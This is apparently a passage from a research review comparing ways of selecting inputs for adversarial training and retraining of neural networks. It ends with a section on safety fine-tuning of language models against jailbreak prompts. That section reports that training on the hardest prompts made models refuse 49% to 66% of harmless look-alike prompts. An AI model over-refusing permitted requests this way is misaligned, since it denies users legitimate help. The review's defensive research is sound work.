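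Two of their other figures cast doubt on the size of the lead. The network trained on a random quarter labelled only 71.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.7% for the network trained with every image attacked. Attacking fewer images should normally preserve more accuracy on unaltered images, so the random run may have gone badly for some other reason. Their PGD test also seems weak, because a network without adversarial training scored 11.6% under it, whereas none of the conventionally trained CIFAR-10 networks in Guo and colleagues' study scored above 0.2% under AutoAttack. On MNIST, the lead over a random quarter was 2.3 points.

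Ramesh and colleagues trained models only on the images that attacks affect least, using subsets of several sizes. The table compares the robust accuracy of these models under a 20-step PGD attack with that of models trained on random subsets of the same size.

| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, easy images | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, easy images | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
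| 20% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 19.9% | 14.1% |
| 40% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 23.5% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 25.5% | 22.4% |

The easy images gave better results every time on these two datasets, but their advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to about two points once the subset reached 20%. On 100 classes from ImageNet, they were better by 3.2 points at 5% and 1.9 points at 20%, but worse by 1.1 points at 40%.

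The subsets were equal in size, but finding the easy images takes extra computation, because a tester must first train a network on the whole dataset and track the gradients. An adversarial epoch with ten PGD steps needs about 11 gradient computations per image, and an ordinary epoch needs one. If the ordinary run lasts as many epochs as the adversarial one, it takes as much computation as adversarial training on another 9% of the images. With the same total computation, a tester choosing at random could train on 29% of the dataset instead of 20%. Judging by the figures in the table, a random 29% of CIFAR-10 would give about 39%, as good as the easy 20%. On CIFAR-100 the easy images would still be better by about three points. The extra computation matters less if several models share the same ranking, which Ramesh and colleagues expect to work across different networks.

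They also compared their fixed set of easy images with a method that chooses a new subset every 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, changing the subset gave better robust accuracy at subset sizes of 5% and 20%, but the 5% run took about twice as long, even without counting the preparation. On CIFAR-100, the fixed set was clearly better.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, offer an explanation of why hard images can do harm. They call an image hard if the model gets it wrong for much of training. Such images tend to be unusual for their class or mislabelled.

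Their argument starts with a simple model that separates two classes with a straight boundary. For an image at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary, the model gives the correct class a probability of $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The remaining error, $1-\sigma(d)$, determines how strongly the image affects the model during training. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ reduces the distance to $d-\varepsilon$, which raises the error much more for hard images than for easy ones. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the error rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard image at distance 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy image at distance 4.

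Lee and colleagues observed the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images during adversarial training. When they reduced the size of the training steps at epoch 100, the network began to classify more of the hard images correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images started to fall rapidly. Its accuracy on the easy training images stayed the same. They conclude that the network was memorising the labels of the hard images instead of learning anything general from them. The effect was stronger with larger attacks. Removing hard images from epoch 100 on improved robust accuracy by more than removing hard images improved clean accuracy in ordinary training.

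Because they found no practical way to decide how many images to remove, they keep every image and soften the labels instead. The training target for a clear image of a cat might give "cat" almost all the probability, while the target for a hard image spreads more of it over the other classes, which should make the network less likely to memorise that image. They report that this improves robustness across several datasets and training methods.

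These results are a reason for caution about ranking images by sensitivity or uncertainty. Both favour images near a decision boundary, and Lee and colleagues found that a network can fit such images only by memorising them. That would help explain why uncertainty-based selection did so badly in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Ye and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, but they chose only which images to attack, not which to train on.

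Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether selection beats random choice under strong attacks when both use equal resources. Under AutoAttack, ten established methods did worse than random selection, and one new method did better by a few points. Ye and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues found advantages over random selection, but they tested only with PGD. Testing their finished models with AutoAttack would take little compute compared with training them and would show how much of the advantage is real.

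### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images, sometimes by a lot. When Guo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on attacked versions of every image, its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 73%, compared with 91% after ordinary training. The figures were the same on Fashion-MNIST, while on MNIST the drop was less than one percentage point.

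One-off retraining seems to reduce clean accuracy much less. After Wang, Chen and colleagues retrained on a tenth of their generated inputs, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on SVHN and by less than 0.3 points on the other three datasets. This could mean that retraining makes models more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. But they may have tested on old attacks, so it could also mean that the models learned to handle those attacks and otherwise changed very little. Testing the retrained models with AutoAttack would distinguish between these explanations.

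Selection affects clean and robust accuracy differently. On SVHN, Guo and colleagues' networks had higher clean accuracy with Core-set than with random selection (84.0% against 81.3%) but lower robust accuracy (23.7% against 28.2%). Comparing them on clean accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the less robust network.

Selection can also give higher clean accuracy than random selection with little loss of robust accuracy. DFAL, one of the ten methods, ranks images by sensitivity, choosing those that need the smallest alteration to change their label. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, it gave a clean accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 70.0% for random selection, and its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. With ResNet18, it gained almost six points of clean accuracy and lost half a point of robust accuracy. Anyone who expects mostly ordinary images would probably prefer the networks retrained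 with DFAL. On MNIST, however, DFAL gained only 0.1 points of clean accuracy and lost more than 11 points of robust accuracy.

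## Whether diversity or failure count predicts the retraining gain

When Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods on classification tasks, the one that found the most failures produced the smallest gain from retraining. If models learned most from their failures, that method should have produced the best retrained model.

Zhang and colleagues used handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDb), Android apps that a model sorts into harmful and harmless (AndroZoo), and road images from which a model predicts a steering angle (Udacity). Each of their 30 settings paired a model with a pool of test inputs. The pool held only ordinary test data in 13 settings, while in the other 17 half of it was ordinary and half was shifted in some way, for example attacked inputs, blurred images or apps from later years. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs from every pool, an average of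 125. They then retrained the model on the chosen inputs and measured its gain in accuracy on those left in the pool.

The table gives averages over the 22 classification settings for six of the methods and for random selection. KMNC (k-multisection neuron coverage) divides each neuron's output range into sections and favours inputs that reach new sections. PACE groups the candidates and picks representative inputs from each group.

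| Selection | Misclassifications | Clusters of misclassifications | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105.1 | 10.2 | −0.28 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 6.9 | 3.59 |
| Entropy | 58.6 | 7.1 | 3.69 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.7 | 4.31 |
| Random selection | 15.6 | 2.7 | about 4.2 |
| KMNC | 13.5 | 2.2 | 4.37 |
| PACE | 13.1 | 2.5 | 4.15 |

DSA, which favours inputs unlike the training data, selected nearly seven times as many misclassified inputs as random selection. But it gave a smaller retraining gain than random selection in at least 20 of the 22 settings, and DeepGini gave a smaller gain than random selection in at least 16. The number of failures in a selection was therefore a poor predictor of the retraining gain.

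The number of clusters predicted the retraining gain no better than the number of failures did. DSA found the most clusters as well as the most failures, so repeated failures alone can't explain its middling gain. Geometric diversity and KMNC look for varied inputs whether or not the model fails on them, and the models handled most of those inputs correctly. If diversity helped in this comparison, it was diversity among the inputs rather than among the failures.

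DSA's average combines very different results from different kinds of data. On ordinary film reviews, its selections contained 116 to 124 failures but only two or three clusters, while random selection found 18 to 25 failures in three or four clusters. Repetition could explain DSA's poor gains on the reviews, but not its results on Android apps, where it found more clusters than any other method in all five shifted settings and still lowered accuracy in four of them.

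Some cluster counts are wrong. In one Android setting, random selection found an average of 0.25 misclassifications but 4.25 clusters of them, which is impossible. Two film-review settings also have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods. These errors are too small to account for DSA's lead, but they make small differences in the cluster averages unreliable.

### How a selection full of failures can lower accuracy

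Retraining can spoil correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. If a model has accuracy $a$, and retraining corrects a share $f$ of its failures but spoils a share $b$ of its correct answers, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-a)f - ab$$

When the model is already accurate, the second term matters much more. On the pool that included Android apps from 2018, the model labelled 96.3% correctly, so fixing every failure would have added less than four points. Retraining on DSA's selection lowered accuracy by 23.3 points, so it must have made about a quarter of the model's correct answers wrong.

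On the pool with apps from 2019, DSA's selection lowered accuracy by 27.9 points. These two settings account for much of its poor average. Without them, DSA would no longer look harmful overall, but its average gain of about 2.3 points would still be far below KMNC's 4.7.

The likely cause is that Zhang and colleagues retrained the Android models on the selected apps alone, and the models had mislabelled nearly every app that DSA chose. Retraining on such a set does little to preserve the answers the models already had right. A small set can also be unrepresentative without containing many failures. A selection whose features had a high standard deviation contained only about four failures, yet it lowered accuracy by about 14 points in each of the same two settings.

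The study also puts failure-finding methods at a disadvantage by measuring gains on the inputs left after selection. The more failures a method selects, the fewer remain for the retrained model to correct. On ordinary MNIST images, one network made about 132 errors in 10,000. DSA selected about 60 of them on average, so even perfect retraining could have raised accuracy on the remaining images by at most about 0.7 points. Random selection took about one error, which left room for a gain of 1.3 points.

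The actual gains were 0.42 points for DSA and 0.96 for random selection. DSA therefore achieved 58% of its possible gain and random selection 72%, a much smaller difference than between the raw gains. The effect is weaker in pools with thousands of failures, and it can't produce losses like those on the Android apps. Evaluating every method on the same separate test set would remove the effect.

### The four adversarial settings

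Adversarial pools gave the largest gains. The table shows the gain in percentage points, with the average number of failures in the selection in brackets. Zhang and colleagues measure the steering model's accuracy by the size of its errors and count its failures by averaging over several error limits. The gain from random selection for that model is an estimate from the study's averages.

| Pool | Random selection | Neuron coverage | KMNC | DSA |
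|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 38.3 (61) | about 37 (2) | 37.4 (15) | 37.0 (125) |
| Udacity road images | 23 to 26 (56) | 35.8 (122) | 32.3 (100) | not applicable |
| Android apps | 5.5 (11) | 5.5 (66) | 6.5 (11) | −9.2 (124) |
| IMDb film reviews | 7.5 (39) | 9.7 (0) | 8.7 (22) | 6.0 (121) |

On the digits, the number of failures ranged from two to 125, but the gains differed by little more than a point. The number of clusters did not predict the gain either. DSA's 125 failures fell into about seven clusters and KMNC's 15 into two or three, yet the two selections produced similar gains. DeepGini covered more than 16 clusters but gained only about 33 points.

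The road-image results give mixed support for failure count as a predictor of the retraining gain. Neuron coverage and KMNC found about twice as many failures as random selection and also gained more. But PACE gained 40.7 points and the standard-deviation method 40.2, with about as many failures as random selection.

On the film reviews, the inputs chosen by neuron coverage included no misclassifications, yet retraining on them together with the original data raised accuracy by 9.67 points, two points more than random selection did. The gain therefore can't have come from training on corrected mistakes.

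On the digits, the original network labelled 98.7% of ordinary images correctly but only about half of the mixed pool, so it must have failed on nearly every attacked image. A selection with only two failures therefore contained almost no attacked images. Adding about 125 ordinary digits to the training data could hardly have taught the network to resist attacks, but its accuracy still rose by about 37 points.

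The attacks were made against the original network, so many may have stopped working simply because retraining changed its parameters. If so, retraining on the original data with no selected inputs would have produced much of the gain, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that control. DeepReduce's result on MNIST doesn't fit this explanation. The method, which tries to match the neuron coverage and output distribution of the whole pool, selected about 60 failures and gained only 9.8 points. If retraining alone broke the old attacks, the gain should have been large here too.

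Accuracy on two of the pools before retraining is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues report 57% for the attacked Android pool and 43% for the attacked reviews, but their other results imply about 91% and 69%. For example, random selection found only 11 failures among 125 apps. If accuracy on the apps was 91%, no method could have gained more than about nine points, so KMNC's one-point lead over random selection is more significant than it looks.

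### Retraining on one cluster at a time

Zhang and colleagues' cluster check is the most direct evidence that repeated failures waste a budget. The earlier figures for digits and film reviews came from this check, which covered three clusters for each of the four kinds of data. Each retraining used most of one cluster, and the table shows the average share of failures it corrected in the rest of that cluster and in the other clusters.

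| Data | Same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 67% | 21% |
| Udacity road images | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| IMDb film reviews | 79% | 16% |

For all 12 clusters, retraining corrected a larger share of the held-out failures in the cluster than of failures elsewhere, but the size of the gap varied. The shares were 56% and 23% for one cluster of reviews, and 98% and 13% for another.

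Whether spreading the budget works better depends on how quickly extra examples from one cluster stop helping. Take two MNIST clusters of equal size and a budget large enough for one of them. Spending it all on the first corrects 67% of that cluster and 21% of the other, an average of 44%. Now suppose the tester splits the budget, and the benefit is proportional to the number of examples. Each cluster gets half the benefit of its own examples and half the spillover from the other:

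$$\tfrac{1}{2}(67\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(21\%) = 44\%$$

The two plans tie, and splitting the budget would do better only if later examples from a cluster help less than earlier ones. That is likely when the examples are near-copies. Retraining on 10%, 20% and 40% of each cluster would show how quickly the benefit shrinks.

The check also lacks a control for the effect of retraining itself. Some failures lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any change to the model will correct them, which may account for part of the improvement in other clusters. The held-out groups must also have been small, because each was 15% of a single cluster and even the weakest MNIST network misclassified only about 510 of the 10,000 ordinary test images.

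The cluster check and the comparison of methods are consistent because they measure different things. The check counts only failures, which is $f$ in the formula above, while the comparison also counts the answers that retraining turns from correct to wrong. Retraining on a selection that covers many clusters can correct many kinds of error and still leave the model less accurate overall.

### Why the case for diversity is weak

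Random selection came close to the best methods throughout. Over all 30 settings, it gained 4.04 points on average, compared with 4.18 for geometric diversity, 4.29 for KMNC, and 4.46 for the surprise score LSA, the best method. KMNC had the highest average in classification, but it beat random selection in only about half of those settings.

PACE was in the statistically best group in eight of the 22 classification settings, compared with two for KMNC and one for geometric diversity. Choosing 200 inputs in every setting for one kind of data took 39 seconds on average with PACE and more than an hour with KMNC. PACE is designed to select representative inputs, so its results fit the pattern in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where networks became less robust when the selected images differed more from the rest of the pool.

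The ranking of the methods also depends on the budget. When the budget grew from 50 to 200 inputs, the standard-deviation method moved from last place to first, and its average gain rose from 0.89 to 4.76 points. Geometric diversity also moved up, while neuron coverage and KMNC moved down, as did DeepGini and entropy. A larger budget can therefore raise the rank of some measures called diversity and lower the rank of others.

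Zhang and colleagues suggest that a varied selection represents the pool better as it grows. A test with larger budgets supports this only in part. They chose between 500 and 1,000 ordinary film reviews, retrained the model and averaged the results:

| Selection | Misclassifications | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 114 | 4.90 |
| Random selection | 109 | 4.50 |
| DeepGini | 356 | 3.42 |
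| Standard deviation | 117 | 1.43 |
| KMNC | 96 | −0.18 |
| DSA | 610 | −3.43 |

Geometric diversity ranked first, slightly ahead of random selection. The standard-deviation method again ranked well below them, and KMNC no longer helped at all. This test used one model and one dataset, so the order might change with others. Still, DSA again found by far the most failures and produced the worst retrained model.

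Other work also gives reason to doubt that coverage explains KMNC's small lead in classification. Yang and colleagues retrained models on examples that raised coverage and on examples that left it unchanged, and found no significant difference in the models' quality.

A strict diversity rule can also exclude useful inputs. SETS, a faster alternative to DeepGD, divides the candidates into groups and takes only one input from each. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues warn that this restriction may limit the gain from retraining in some settings. If two inputs from the same group would improve the model in different ways, SETS can use only one of them.

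Combining diversity with uncertainty could still help. DeepGD, which combines them, did best in its developers' retraining experiments, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They found that choosing inputs for diversity alone gave roughly the same gain as choosing them at random, and that choosing them for failures alone usually gave less.

### Adding the original training data

Retraining on the original training data together with the selected inputs should help the model keep what it has learned, but 125 selected inputs may have little influence among tens of thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues compared this procedure with retraining on the selected inputs alone for the road images and the Android apps, averaging over the selection methods.

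For the steering models, adding the original data increased the gain in 20 of 32 combinations of setting and budget. The average gain was 3.7 points with the original data and 1.7 without it. Nearly all of that advantage came from the adversarial pool. In the other seven settings, the average gain was about 0.3 points with the original data and 0.8 without it.

For the Android apps, retraining on the selection alone worked better in 25 of 28 combinations, by about one point on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that each app is represented by 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99% of them "no". They suggest, but did not test, that a model can pick out the few features that matter more easily when it trains only on the new apps.

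On the pool with apps from 2018, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points when the model trained on the selection alone and by 3.8 points when it also trained on the original data. Leaving out the original data therefore does not fully explain the losses on later apps either.

Including the original data in retraining can therefore matter more than how the new inputs are selected. On the attacked road images, adding the original data changed the average gain by about 20 points, while KMNC and geometric diversity beat random selection by less than 10. For the digits and film reviews, Zhang and colleagues followed an earlier recommendation to include the original data and did not test retraining on the selected inputs alone. Doing so might have changed their ranking of the methods.

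### Safety training of language models

Recent studies of language models have measured parts of the same trade-off, using prompts that try to get a model to answer harmful requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) ranked such prompts by how often two small Llama models gave harmful answers to them, then trained each model on either the hardest half or a random half, mixed with harmless prompts of similar style. On new adversarial prompts, the larger model gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time after training on the hardest half and 7.9% after training on the random half. The smaller model's figures were 3.4% and 6.8%. But training on the hardest half also made the models refuse more harmless prompts that resembled adversarial ones. The larger model refused 49% of them, against 30% after training on the random half, and the smaller refused 66%, against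 52%. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of topics and attack styles in the training data and found that the amount of data mattered more than its variety. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports better robustness to unfamiliar attacks after rewarding a prompt generator for covering more kinds of attack and retraining the model on earlier successful ones. The study made both changes together, so its result does not show how much diversity contributed. None of the three studies compares a selection ranked by failure with an equally large one chosen for diversity.
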